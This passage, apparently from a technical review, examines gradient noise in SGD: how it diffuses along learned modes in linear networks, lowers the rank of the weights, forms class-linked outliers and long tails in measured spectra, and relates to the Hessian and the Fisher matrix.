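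With label noise, D in a two-layer network is still 4(η/B)σ²s² when w reaches s. If σ is greater than s/2, the noise grows until the mode is fully learned, instead of peaking earlier.

### Simulations, and a comparison with isotropic noise

The standard experiment of Corlouer and colleagues has 12 inputs, 12 outputs and a teacher with singular values 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4. SGD starts from small random weights and uses one fresh example per step, with a learning rate of 0.005. The variance along each mode, computed from the full covariance during training, peaked before the network had fully learned that mode. The peak's height was proportional to the learning rate and to 1/B, as the formula predicts. Doubling the width of the hidden layers to 24 did not change the pattern.

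The assumptions of balance and alignment held only in part. A few of the amplitudes that mix modes rose sharply while the network was learning a mode, and were small otherwise. When training started from ordinary random weights, the imbalance between layers hardly changed, but it shrank relative to the size of the weights, mostly because the weights grew. The measured noise still resembled the formula, which suggests that the noise's shape does not depend on exact balance or alignment.

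Langevin dynamics adds isotropic noise, meaning that every weight receives independent noise of equal variance. Under the same assumptions, the diffusion of a mode in a two-layer network is then proportional to w, so it grows as the network learns and is largest when the mode is fully learned. SGD causes no diffusion in the mode at that point.

Histograms of the strongest mode's amplitude at the end of training, without label noise, support this. The amplitude was concentrated at the correct value of 1.0 under SGD and widely spread under isotropic noise. Simulated Gaussian noise with SGD's covariance produced an intermediate spread. Corlouer and colleagues suspect that this spread comes from the simulation's finite time steps, and smaller steps did reduce it. When they added label noise with a variance of 0.1, the amplitude under SGD also fluctuated around its target, with a roughly Gaussian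 distribution.

They also trained a six-layer network on a teacher with five modes. Gradient descent and SGD both learned the modes from strongest to weakest, but SGD took longer. They conclude that the noise changes the timing of learning without fundamentally altering the saddle-to-saddle pattern.

The two-layer formula helps explain why the modes are learned in the same order despite the noise. While w is small, each unit of time raises log w by 2s through the gradient and adds a variance of 8(η/B)s² through the noise. With η = 0.005, B = 1 and s = 1, log w rises by 6.9 in the first 3.5 units of time, with a standard deviation of 0.37. Noise of this size moves the mode's halfway point by about 0.2 units, and the next mode arrives 1.2 units later. The order could still change if two modes had nearly equal strength or if the learning rate were much higher.

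The continuous model predicts timing less reliably. In one comparison, SGD needed 200 units of time to learn all the modes, and a simulation of the continuous model with the same noise covariance needed 30. So the covariance alone does not determine how long learning takes.

### Noise that lowers the rank of the weights

These results concern the rank of the noise covariance Σ, which is different from the rank of W or of a single weight matrix. The rank of the weights is the number of independent patterns the network passes on. Several papers show that SGD noise can lower the rank of the weights, but this does not show that the noise itself has low rank.

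*Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023) studies linear networks with more than two layers on matrix completion. The task is to fill in a matrix's missing entries by finding the lowest-rank matrix that fits the observed ones. Each SGD step uses one observed entry, and the loss includes L2 regularisation of strength λ.

For a given W, the smallest penalty over all ways of dividing it among the layers is λL times the sum of its singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. With three layers the power is 2/3, so the penalty rises very steeply near zero. This pushes small singular values to zero, while large ones can remain large. As a result, the loss has local minima of different ranks, and gradient descent can get stuck in one whose rank is too high.

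SGD can leave such a minimum, because the penalty prevents a perfect fit and so keeps the noise alive. Wang and Jacot define a region around all the minima of rank r or less, and prove two things about it for a sufficiently small learning rate:

- Once SGD is inside the region, it never leaves.
- From any starting point, SGD eventually enters the region, if r is at least one.

SGD can jump from a higher rank to a lower one, but not back. It cannot return because the data act only weakly on very small singular values. The penalty outweighs their effect whichever entry SGD draws, so the small values keep shrinking. A jump to lower rank requires an unlikely sequence of draws. If SGD happens to draw entries from the same r columns for long enough, no data counteract the penalty on the weights that serve the other columns, and it shrinks those weights almost to zero.

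Under Langevin dynamics, the weights always have some chance of returning to a minimum of higher rank, because the Gaussian noise acts in every direction. Two features of SGD prevent this return. The gradient for each layer contains the matrices of all the other layers as factors, so a hidden direction with no incoming and no outgoing weights receives no gradient from any example. SGD's noise is also bounded, because each step uses one of a finite number of gradients, whereas a Gaussian step can be arbitrarily large.

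The rank of the noise does not explain the asymmetry. Wang and Jacot's experiments used a 2 by 2 matrix with three known entries, which amounts to three training examples. In their three-layer network with 10,400 weights, Σ therefore has rank at most two both before and after the jump.

Two of the known entries were 1, and the third was a small number, 0.25 in one run. Setting the missing entry to 4 in that run gives a rank-one matrix, but when the third entry is small, gradient descent almost always settles on a rank-two matrix. With a high learning rate and a strong penalty, SGD jumped to rank one after about 2,000 steps. Runs that branched off after the jump, with both settings reduced, recovered the missing entry, while runs that branched off earlier failed. In a harder version with 0.1 as the third entry, all five four-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but none of the five three-layer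 networks did.

The theorem gives little information about how soon a jump will come. Its lower bound on the probability of entering the region is (r/m)^T, where m is the smaller dimension of the matrix and T is at least of order 1/(λη). The successful run had λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, so with T = 50 the bound would be about 10⁻¹⁵. Wang and Jacot concede that the average wait can be "absurdly large". They also concede that their proof requires an extremely small learning rate, especially for deep networks, although depth made jumps more likely in their experiments. The proof also assumes that SGD draws entries independently. Most training programs instead go through a shuffled dataset, which rules out long runs of entries from a few columns.

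The jumps also continue past the correct rank. Given unlimited time, SGD ends up at rank one or below even if the true matrix has a higher rank, so the effect helps only if training stops before the rank falls too low.

*On the Analysis of Trajectories of Gradient Descent* (2018) seems to conflict with Wang and Jacot's result. It reports that in two-layer linear networks, the rank of W never decreases under SGD or under gradient descent with added noise. The two findings are compatible if the older one concerns exact rank, because Wang and Jacot's regions use an approximate rank that discounts small singular values. A singular value that shrinks exponentially never reaches zero, so it still counts towards the exact rank even once it is negligible.

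### Label noise and the choice between equivalent weights

As with ReLU neurons, one can rescale the layers without changing W, and noise can affect which of these equivalent weights SGD reaches. In a network with two weights and w₂w₁ = 1, the total variance of the gradient under label noise is proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the weights (1, 1) and about 100 for (10, 0.1). *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) analyses deep linear networks on the premise that SGD with a small learning rate favours the minima where the gradient fluctuates least.

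Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion (2024), in *SGD vs GD*, prove that label noise also reduces the rank of the weights in a two-layer network. They place the two weight matrices side by side in one matrix Θ, with a row for each hidden neuron and a column for each input and output. They track the determinant of ΘᵀΘ, which is the product of the squared singular values of Θ. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps this determinant constant, so if Θ starts with full rank, it stays that way. With label noise, the determinant decays exponentially, at a rate proportional to the learning rate, the variance of the label noise and the number of outputs.

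The decay occurs because each update multiplies Θ by a matrix that stretches some directions and shrinks others by matching amounts. If a step stretches one direction by 10 per cent and shrinks another by 10 per cent, the product of the two lengths changes by a factor of 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. This decrease is second-order in the step size, so it disappears when the steps are infinitely small and smooth. Random steps are larger relative to the time they represent, so the decreases accumulate.

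Label noise that affects all outputs independently can fill all C × d₀ dimensions, the most that a linear network allows, so it does not have low rank by the standard of the earlier bound. This same noise drives the weights towards lower rank. For ordinary SGD without label noise, Varre and colleagues find that the decay of the determinant depends on the total variance of the gradient with respect to W, summed over training. The rank of the noise does not appear in the formula. Since this variance falls with the loss when the network can fit the data, the determinant shrinks less in a network that converges quickly.

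A vanishing determinant shows only that at least one singular value is approaching zero. It is also uninformative when the hidden layer has fewer neurons than there are inputs and outputs combined, because the determinant is then zero from the start. To track the other singular values, Varre and colleagues derive an equation for each one in the single-output case. One term pushes the values apart, raising the larger of each pair and lowering the smaller, while a random term tends to pull them towards zero. They have not solved the full equation. In a simulation with five inputs, two outputs and ten hidden neurons, label noise drove three of the first layer's five singular values towards zero, leaving two, the number of outputs. Without label noise, those three stayed at about their original size.

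*On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effect in individual neurons of very wide networks with one output. Label noise makes each neuron's output weight oscillate, and every random change in that weight reduces the squared length of the neuron's input weights by roughly the square of the change. The input weights therefore shrink first, which takes the network out of the regime in which weights barely move from their starting values. They turn towards the direction that the target depends on only after this shrinking.

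## What do measured noise spectra show in real networks?

In classifiers with C classes, the gradient noise usually has about C − 1 outlier directions with high variance, followed by a long tail of weaker ones. The outliers come from differences between the classes in the data, and adding outputs to the network does not add outliers. Some networks have no gap between the outliers and the tail. The tail's share of the variance differs widely between networks, and the usual ways of measuring a spectrum tend to understate that share.

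### Measuring a matrix too large to store

For ResNet-18, which has 11 million weights, Σ has about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ entries and would take about 500 terabytes to store. Two methods find its eigenvalues without storing the full matrix.

One uses inner products between gradients. Let A be the P by N matrix whose columns are the deviations gᵢ − g, so that Σ = AAᵀ/N. The Gram matrix AᵀA/N has only one row and one column per example, and it has the same non-zero eigenvalues as Σ. If u is an eigenvector of the Gram matrix with eigenvalue λ, then

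Σ(Au) = A(AᵀA/N)u = λ(Au),

so Au is an eigenvector of Σ with the same eigenvalue. With 5,000 examples, the Gram matrix has 25 million entries, which fit in a laptop's memory. It gives the whole spectrum of the sampled gradients, including the tail.

The other method, Lanczos iteration, only needs to multiply Σ by a vector v. One pass through the data does this, because

Σv = (1/N) ∑ᵢ (gᵢᵀv) gᵢ − (gᵀv) g.

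The iteration starts from a random vector, multiplies it by Σ, subtracts the components along the earlier vectors, rescales the result to unit length and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the components with large eigenvalues most. After m steps, projecting Σ onto the m vectors therefore gives a small m by m matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the largest eigenvalues of Σ. The same procedure works for the Hessian, where each multiplication takes two rounds of backpropagation.

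Lanczos iteration converges quickly to well-separated eigenvalues and slowly to crowded ones, so a short run finds outliers well but resolves the tail poorly. In *Hessian Surgery*, Vigna and Bontemps (2026) ran ten steps on the Hessian of a ResNet-50 with 23.6 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. They found eight clear outliers, ranging from 829 down to 20, then a ninth value near zero and a tenth of −1.1, which they attribute to sampling noise. They consider this consistent with nine outliers, one fewer than the number of classes, though only eight are distinct.

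Both methods usually work on a sample of the training data, which distorts the measured spectrum. A sample of n gradients gives at most n − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, however many Σ has. The total variance is still right on average, but it is spread over fewer directions, so the top directions appear to hold a larger share of it than they do. If the noise had equal variance in 50,000 directions, a sample of 5,000 gradients would give 4,999 noisy directions with about ten times the true variance on average, and some would appear more than three times as noisy as others.

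Sampling also rotates the top Hessian directions. Vigna and Bontemps compared the top nine directions from small samples with those from 512 images. The average angle between the two subspaces was 24° with 128 images and 14° with 256. The 512 images are only about one per cent of the training set, so the error relative to the full Hessian could be larger.

### Why a classifier has about C − 1 outliers

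Suppose that class c has N_c examples with average gradient g_c. The deviation of one example from the overall mean is the deviation of its class average, g_c − g, plus its own deviation from that average, gᵢ − g_c. The second kind of deviation sums to zero within each class, so the cross terms vanish and Σ splits exactly into two parts:

Σ = ∑_c (N_c/N)(g_c − g)(g_c − g)ᵀ + (1/N) ∑_c ∑_{i in c} (gᵢ − g_c)(gᵢ − g_c)ᵀ.

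The first sum is the between-class part. It has one term per class, and the weighted deviations of the class averages add up to zero, so its rank is at most C − 1. The within-class part can have rank as high as N − C. For CIFAR-10 these limits are 9 and 49,990, which add up to the overall limit of 49,999.

The split also limits the number of outliers. Adding a matrix of rank C − 1 can lift at most C − 1 eigenvalues above the largest eigenvalue of the within-class part. If the within-class part has no outliers of its own, Σ can have at most C − 1 outliers, although its rank may be N − 1.

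Whether they appear depends on how much the examples of a class have in common. Before training, a classifier with ten classes gives every class a probability of about 0.1. Each example's residual is then close to −0.9 for its own class and 0.1 for the others, so all examples of a class push the outputs in the same direction. Their inputs are also more alike than inputs from different classes. Their gradients therefore share a component that remains after averaging, while the differences between them are spread over many directions.

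Outliers can appear even when the between-class part accounts for little of the variance. Suppose it accounts for 10 per cent, spread evenly over nine directions, and the within-class part accounts for the other 90 per cent, spread evenly over 49,990 directions. Each of the nine then has about 600 times the variance of any other direction.

### How well the class averages predict the top directions

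Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, used this split to test whether the class averages account for the top directions. They trained three small image classifiers with plain SGD, four times each:

- a fully connected network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons, on 10,000 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits;
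- a convolutional network with two convolutional layers, on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10;
- a convolutional network with three convolutional layers and batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the mean and variance of the batch, on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10.

The overlap between two nine-dimensional subspaces was measured as the average squared cosine of the angles between them, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random subspaces in the weight space of the first network, which has about 235,000 weights, would have an overlap of about 0.00004.

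In the first two networks, nine noise eigenvalues stood clearly above the rest. The subspace spanned by the class-average gradients overlapped almost completely with the top nine noise directions throughout training, and these overlapped almost completely with the top nine Hessian directions. Averaging gradients by class can therefore approximate these nine directions without an eigenvalue calculation on a matrix with billions of entries.

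Liao and Kyrillidis also tested whether this subspace remains stable during training. Earlier work had compared the top directions at successive checkpoints and found them nearly unchanged, but that can happen because the weights hardly moved. Their instability measure therefore divides the change in the subspace by the distance the weights moved. They tried subspaces of 5, 9, 10, 15 and 20 dimensions, and only the nine-dimensional one was consistently stable by this measure. Smaller subspaces leave out part of a group of directions that rotate among themselves, and larger ones include unstable directions from the bulk.

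For gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the paper proves a bound on how fast the subspace of class averages can turn. The subspace turns slowly if the Hessian, both overall and for each class, maps the gradient mostly back into the subspace, and if the class averages remain well separated. Both conditions held in the first two networks after the initial period. The paper leaves open why the class averages dominate Σ.

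The third network did not fit this pattern. Neither the noise nor the Hessian had a clear gap after the ninth eigenvalue, and the subspace of class averages had an overlap of only about 0.6 with the top nine Hessian directions. The top directions were also unstable, although they looked almost identical from one checkpoint to the next.

This network has both batch normalisation and an extra layer, so the comparison alone cannot identify the cause. But *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* compared otherwise similar networks with and without batch normalisation and found that batch normalisation shrinks the outliers. It also complicates the definition of Σ. During training, each example's output depends on the other examples in the batch, so a single example has no gradient of its own, and the noise of a batch is no longer an average of independent contributions.

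### Earlier evidence for class structure

The link between outliers and classes comes from research on the Hessian. Studies of small networks had found about C outliers, where C is the number of classes. Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, explained the outliers in large networks, including ResNet-50 and VGG16 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. The outliers come from the part of the Hessian that contains products of output derivatives. Papyan sorted these derivatives by the true class c of the example and by the output c′, which gives C² groups. In trained networks, the averages of groups with the same true class lie close together, forming C clusters. The inner products between the cluster centres predicted the top C eigenvalues of this part of the Hessian with small errors.

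In the first epochs (passes through the training data), the group averages clustered by output. They switched to clustering by true class at around epoch 10 for VGG16 and epoch 18 for ResNet-50.

Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, found a fuller pattern in the Hessian and related matrices:

| Part of the spectrum | Number of eigenvalues | Cause |
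|---|---|---|
| Isolated top outlier | 1 | Overall mean |
| Main group of outliers | C − 1 | Differences between class averages |
| Smaller outliers, or "mini-bulk" | C(C − 1) | Differences between pairs of true class and possible label |
| Main bulk | The rest | Variation within these pairs |

Papyan tested each cause by subtracting the corresponding matrix and checking that the matching feature vanished from the spectrum. The first three rows add up to C² eigenvalues, or 100 for CIFAR-10 and a million for ImageNet. So even in the Hessian, a count of C or C − 1 includes only the most prominent outliers.

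Only the split into between-class and within-class parts carries over to the noise. The isolated top outlier does not, because it comes from the overall mean, which Σ subtracts. The pairs also disappear, because they arise from the Hessian's weighting of every label to which the network assigns some probability, whereas SGD computes gradients only for the labels in the training set.

### Outliers count clusters in the data, not outputs

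Li and Huang link the number of noisy directions to the number of outputs. A standard classifier has one output per class, so it cannot show whether the number of outputs or the number of classes matters. *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* separated the two by training LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with 100 outputs instead of ten, and found that the number of outliers in the spectrum did not change.

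A theoretical model supports the same conclusion. *High-Dimensional SGD Aligns with Emerging Outlier Eigenspaces* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues, 2024) studies a two-layer ReLU network with one output, trained on four Gaussian clusters centred at μ, −μ, ν and −ν, where μ and ν are perpendicular. The clusters at ±μ have one label and those at ±ν have the other, so no single-layer network can separate the two classes. The paper tracks both the Hessian and the second moment of the gradients, which equals Σ + ggᵀ.

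At the start, each matrix had one outlier for the readout weights. When SGD reached a good classifier, four outliers emerged during training, one for each cluster, even though the network had only one output and the data had only two labels. From some starting points, SGD reached a poor classifier that distinguished fewer clusters, with correspondingly fewer outliers.

Ben Arous and colleagues also prove that SGD moves towards these directions. Their simplest case is a single-layer classifier for C Gaussian clusters, one per class, trained on one fresh example per step. If the clusters are tight enough and the learning rate small enough, then after a number of steps proportional to the input dimension, the weights for each class lie almost entirely in the span of the top C eigenvectors of that class's block of either matrix. For both matrices, these eigenvectors span nearly the same space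 as the cluster centres. In the two-layer model, the weights of each hidden neuron similarly align with two directions and the readout weights with four.

These theorems establish alignment for the weights but not for the noise, most of which can lie in other directions. One simulation of the single-layer model has ten classes, 1,000 input dimensions, cluster centres of length 1 and a variance of 0.1 in each dimension. The gradient for each class's weights is the input multiplied by a number. The squared length of the input averages about 101. The ten directions of the cluster centres contribute only about 2 of this, with 1 from the centre and 1 (ten times 0.1) from the scatter. So about 98 per cent of the second moment of the gradient lies outside the directions that the theorem identifies. If the number of input dimensions grows while everything else stays fixed, this share approaches 100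 per cent. The theorem still holds, because it requires each bulk eigenvalue to be small but does not limit their sum.

### The long tail

To study the tail, *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* held the weights of a network fixed, drew 5,000 batches and recorded the gradient of each. It then fitted a power law to the 1,000 largest eigenvalues of the covariance:

λ_j = λ₁ j^(−s),

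where λ_j is the j-th largest eigenvalue. The exponent s measures how fast the variance falls. With s = 1, the hundredth direction has a hundredth of the variance of the first.

LeNet's spectrum had exponents between about 1.26 and 1.43 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 70 neurons and batch normalisation had a much flatter spectrum, with an exponent of about 0.87 on MNIST. Training barely changed the exponents. LeNet usually had C − 1 outlier eigenvalues above the fitted line, and the ninth could be ten times as large as the tenth.

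The paper reports a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of the fit, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the eigenvalues and the fitted law. At the 5 per cent level, the test rejects the power law if the gap exceeds 0.043. The gap was about 0.02 for LeNet but nearly 0.042 for the fully connected network, which barely passed. The threshold is also too lenient because it assumes 1,000 independent values and a law chosen in advance, whereas the exponent was estimated from the same eigenvalues. These results support a long, smooth decline better than an exact power law.

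The decline persisted with batch sizes from 1 to 10,000, with randomly shuffled labels, and on a table of measurements from medieval manuscripts with only ten input features. It therefore does not require the statistics of natural images or a meaningful relation between inputs and labels. Networks with ten neurons per hidden layer failed the test, and a four-layer linear network narrowly failed it.

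In *Optimizing Information-theoretical Generalization Bounds via Anisotropic Noise in SGLD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found a far steeper spectrum. They trained a four-layer convolutional network with 11,330 weights on 10,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Throughout training, the largest eigenvalue of Σ was about 10 million times the 500th. LeNet's exponents would give a ratio of only a few thousand, and the fully connected network's exponent would give about 200.

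The outliers raise the first eigenvalue above the trend by a factor of about ten, which could explain only part of this difference. Late in training, a few examples that the network still gets wrong might dominate Σ and make its spectrum steeper, but this cannot be the whole explanation because the ratio was about the same from the start. Until someone measures both networks with the same method, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the networks and how much from the calculation.

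### Is the noise Gaussian?

The diffusion model assumes nearly Gaussian noise, but some researchers have argued that gradient noise has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a Gaussian distribution.

*On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* traces much of the disagreement to two different measurements, one of gradient values across weights within a single batch and the other of a single weight's gradient across batches. Only the second measures the noise that random batches cause. The first mixes weights with very different variances, which produces heavy tails even if the noise in each weight is Gaussian. On LeNet with CIFAR-10 before training, the values across weights fitted a power law in 82 per cent of batches, but the values across batches did not fit one for any weight.

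For each weight, the paper also tested whether the skewness and kurtosis of 100 sampled gradients were compatible with a Gaussian distribution. On MNIST, the share of LeNet's weights that passed grew with the batch size:

| Batch size | Weights compatible with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 30 | 51% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 76% |

The central limit theorem predicts this trend for averages over larger batches. But if all the noise were Gaussian, about 95 per cent of weights should pass a test at the 5 per cent level, so the noise in many weights remains clearly non-Gaussian even at a batch size of 1,000. For ResNet-18, about 93 per cent passed at a batch size of 100. The tests also treat each weight separately, while the diffusion model requires the noise to be jointly Gaussian across weights, which does not follow from its being Gaussian in each one.

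### How much of the variance lies outside the top directions?

The share of variance outside the top C directions is easy to measure once one has the top eigenvalues. The total variance needs no eigenvalue calculation, because it equals the average squared length of the single-example gradients minus the squared length of their mean:

tr Σ = (1/N) ∑ᵢ ‖gᵢ‖² − ‖g‖².

When only a fitted exponent is available, one can estimate the share by summing the power law. The table gives these estimates for three of the fits, first over the 1,000 directions the test covered and then over 50,000, assuming the law continues that far. The last column is the effective rank, (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²).

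| Network and data | Exponent s | Outside the top ten, of 1,000 | Outside the top ten, of 50,000 | Effective rank, of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST, untrained | 1.43 | 26% | 28% | 7 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10, trained | 1.26 | 38% | 44% | 13 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, trained | 0.87 | 72% | 87% | 310 |

For LeNet, these shares are probably too high, because the calculation ignores how far the outliers rise above the fitted line. If all nine outliers were ten times as high as the line, the 44 per cent share for CIFAR-10 would fall to about 8 per cent. Subsampling lowers the shares by making the top directions look stronger than they are. Outliers affect the figure for the fully connected network less, because batch normalisation makes them small, but that figure depends more on the tail continuing beyond the first 1,000 directions.

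LeNet's gradient noise on CIFAR-10 has an estimated effective rank of 13, but by the same estimate 44 per cent of the variance lies outside the top ten directions.

The network that Wang and colleagues measured comes closest to having low-rank noise in a strong sense. Its Σ has at most 9,999 non-zero eigenvalues, and each one after the 500th is at most a ten-millionth of the largest. Together, these later eigenvalues account for less than 0.1 per cent of the variance, so almost all the noise lies in 500 of the 11,330 directions. That is still 50 times the number of classes, and the ratio is not enough to work out how the variance is divided among the 500. In the fully connected network, by contrast, nearly 60 per cent of the variance lies beyond the 500th direction, according to the fitted law.

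For a classifier with a clear gap in its noise spectrum, "low-rank" can safely mean that about C − 1 directions each have much more noise than any other. Whether these directions together hold most of the variance has to be checked against the trace, and the estimates here range from most of the variance to a small fraction of it. Restricted diffusion requires the remaining directions to have no noise, which neither meaning of "low-rank" implies.

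## How closely does the noise follow the curvature of the loss?

The noise covariance Σ and the Hessian H have roughly the same leading directions, but the noise in a direction is generally not proportional to the curvature there. Many theoretical papers assume that it is and replace Σ with H or a constant multiple of it. The justification is a chain of approximations that usually doesn't hold for trained networks.

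### The argument for proportionality

The chain starts from the Hessian. If one leaves out the second derivatives of the network's outputs, what remains of H is the Gauss-Newton matrix,

G = (1/N) ∑ᵢ JᵢᵀSᵢJᵢ,

where Sᵢ is the C by C matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For squared loss, Sᵢ is the identity matrix. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, give a bound on the omitted part that shrinks with the residuals, provided that the outputs are smooth functions of the weights.

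The Fisher information matrix F is defined by treating the network as a probability model. For each training input, we draw a label from the network's predicted probabilities and compute the gradient for that label. F is the average outer product of this gradient with itself, over all inputs and drawn labels. If π is the vector of predicted probabilities and e_y is the vector with a 1 for the drawn label y and 0 elsewhere, the residual is π − e_y. Averaged over drawn labels, the outer product of this residual with itself is diag(π) − ππᵀ. This equals Sᵢ for cross-entropy loss, so F equals G. The same holds for squared loss if we treat the output as the mean of a Gaussian with unit variance.

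The empirical Fisher matrix uses the labels in the training set instead of drawn ones:

F̂ = (1/N) ∑ᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ = Σ + ggᵀ.

Near a minimum the full gradient g is close to zero, so Σ is close to F̂. The whole argument is then that Σ ≈ F̂ ≈ F = G ≈ H.

| Step | Condition | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Σ ≈ F̂ | The full gradient is small compared with single-example gradients | Early in training |
| F̂ ≈ F | The labels follow the network's predicted probabilities | Networks that fit their training labels |
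| F = G | Cross-entropy loss, or squared loss with a Gaussian model | Holds exactly |
| G ≈ H | The residuals are small, or only the outliers of H matter | Early in training, and in the bulk of the spectrum |

Replacing drawn labels with actual ones is the weakest step. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct label of an example a probability of p = 0.9. The curvature of the loss with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p) = 0.09, but the squared residual is (1 − p)² = 0.01, so the example adds nine times as much to F as to F̂. If ten examples have this input and one of them carries the other label, that one has a squared residual of 0.81, and the average over the ten is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81)/10 = 0.09. The two matrices agree in this case because the network's confidence and its accuracy are both 90 per cent. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, each example adds less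 to F̂ than to F, and the matrices no longer agree.

Kunstner and colleagues give two conditions for this. Some setting of the weights must reproduce the true probabilities of the labels, and there must be enough data to find it. A small model tends to fail the first condition. A large network may meet it, but typically has too little data for its size and fits the training labels almost perfectly. That fit makes F̂ nearly zero while H stays positive.

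High accuracy does not guarantee the first condition either. In Kunstner and colleagues' logistic regression examples, the models that violated it were at least 85 per cent accurate, and the model that met it was 73 per cent accurate. F̂ was a good approximation only for that model. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had already described the empirical Fisher as a much less useful curvature matrix than the Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues suggest calling the empirical Fisher the second moment of the gradient instead.

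Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) further object, in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, that each training example has one fixed label. The predicted probabilities can therefore match the data only by giving that label a probability of 1, which a softmax classifier reaches only with infinite weights. This rules out an exact match on a training set of distinct inputs, but not in the large-sample case of Kunstner and colleagues, where similar inputs with different labels average out.

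Σ and H also have different units. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies H by ten and Σ by a hundred, so any factor that relates Σ to H must scale with the loss.

### Squared loss: the noise shrinks and the curvature stays

For squared loss and one output, the factor comes from the squared residuals, which weight the examples in Σ but not in G. If their size is unrelated to the Jacobians, one can average the two separately. The average squared residual is 2L, which gives

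Σ ≈ 2L H.

Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, derive this formula near a local minimum and call the separate averaging the decoupling approximation. They also neglect ggᵀ, treat the Jacobians as constant around the minimum, and drop the second derivatives of the outputs. They justify the last step with Papyan's finding that the second-derivative term does not contribute to the outlier eigenvalues of H, so the formula is less well supported for the bulk of the spectrum. With C outputs, the factor becomes 2L/C, but only if the residuals are equally large in every output and uncorrelated between outputs.

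The formula correctly gives zero noise at zero loss. Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, point out that theories in which Σ is a fixed multiple of H get this case wrong, because they predict that SGD can escape from a sharp minimum with zero loss. The paper derives the same factor of 2L by assuming instead that all examples have nearly the same loss. With weight decay, the gradient of the data loss is not zero at the minimum, because it balances the gradient of the penalty, so one has to subtract a rank-one matrix from the formula.

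Both assumptions can fail badly in a model with two weights and four examples. Two examples depend only on the first weight and have residuals of 1 and −1, and the other two depend only on the second weight and have residuals of 0.1 and −0.1. Each output has a derivative of 1 with respect to the weight it depends on. The full gradient is zero and the curvature is 0.5 along both weights, but the noise variance is 0.5 along the first weight and 0.005 along the second. The formula predicts about 0.25 along each, which gives the correct total but overestimates the variance along the second weight by a factor of about 50.

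Mori and colleagues tested the decoupling approximation on a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained to classify 10,000 MNIST digits as even or odd. The exact and decoupled matrices had similar eigenvalue distributions before training, after 50 epochs and after 500, except for the very smallest eigenvalues. This is a partial test, since two matrices with equal eigenvalues can have different eigenvectors.

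Mori and colleagues also measured the total variance of the noise in a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, both with squared loss. The variance was roughly proportional to the loss late in training but not early on, and they attribute the early mismatch to the changing Jacobians. They report a similar proportionality for cross-entropy loss. These measurements support the dependence on L, but they do not show how the noise is divided among directions because they include only the total variance.

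### Linear networks with few examples

In linear regression with Gaussian inputs and label noise of variance σ², the proportionality is exact in the limit of infinitely many examples. At the best-fitting weights, Σ = σ²H, which equals 2L H because the loss L there is σ²/2. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026), which compares SGD with a method that keeps only the sign of each gradient component, proves for its own model that the noise in any direction is proportional to the curvature, up to constants.

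Gross and colleagues studied the effect of finite data in a single-layer linear network with 100 inputs. They compared the eigenvalues of the noise with those of σ²H for 1.1, 2 and 50 examples per input dimension. The two spectra differed notably with few examples and were close at 50.

Part of the gap is a difference in scale. Least squares fits some of the label noise, so the average squared residual is σ²(1 − d/N) for d input dimensions and N examples. This is 9 per cent of σ² with 1.1 examples per dimension, 50 per cent with 2, and 98 per cent with 50. Using 2L in place of σ² would correct the scale. The rest of the gap arises because the squared residuals weight some examples more than others, which gives the noise covariance off-diagonal entries in the eigenbasis of H. These entries shrink as the number of examples grows.

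When Σ and H have different eigenvectors, the weights also tend to circulate around the minimum in a preferred direction, even after their distribution has stopped changing. If the eigenvectors are the same, the weights still fluctuate around the minimum but have no preferred direction of circulation. Gross and colleagues found that this effect was largest when the number of examples was close to the number of inputs.

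With more inputs than examples, the model fits the data exactly and the noise vanishes at the solution. Modern networks usually have more weights than examples, so they are far from the regime where Σ and H become proportional.

### Noise as the average squared curvature

Zhang and colleagues avoid the Fisher matrix altogether. Their argument concerns one fully connected layer, which multiplies its input vector a by a weight matrix W, and uses a correspondence called activity–weight duality:

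1. Draw two batches and subtract one batch gradient from the other. Because the batches are independent, half the average outer product of this difference is the batch noise covariance, Σ/B.
2. Pair each example i in the first batch with an example i′ of the same class in the second, choosing the pairs so that their inputs to the layer are as similar as possible.
3. Replacing example i with i′ changes the layer's input by Δa and its output by WΔa. One can produce the same change by keeping the input a and altering the weights. The smallest such alteration is ΔW = (WΔa)aᵀ/‖a‖².
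4. The loss on example i′ at the current weights therefore equals the loss on example i at the altered weights. To first order, the difference between their gradients is hᵢΔw, where hᵢ is the Hessian of the loss on example i alone and Δw is ΔW written as a vector.
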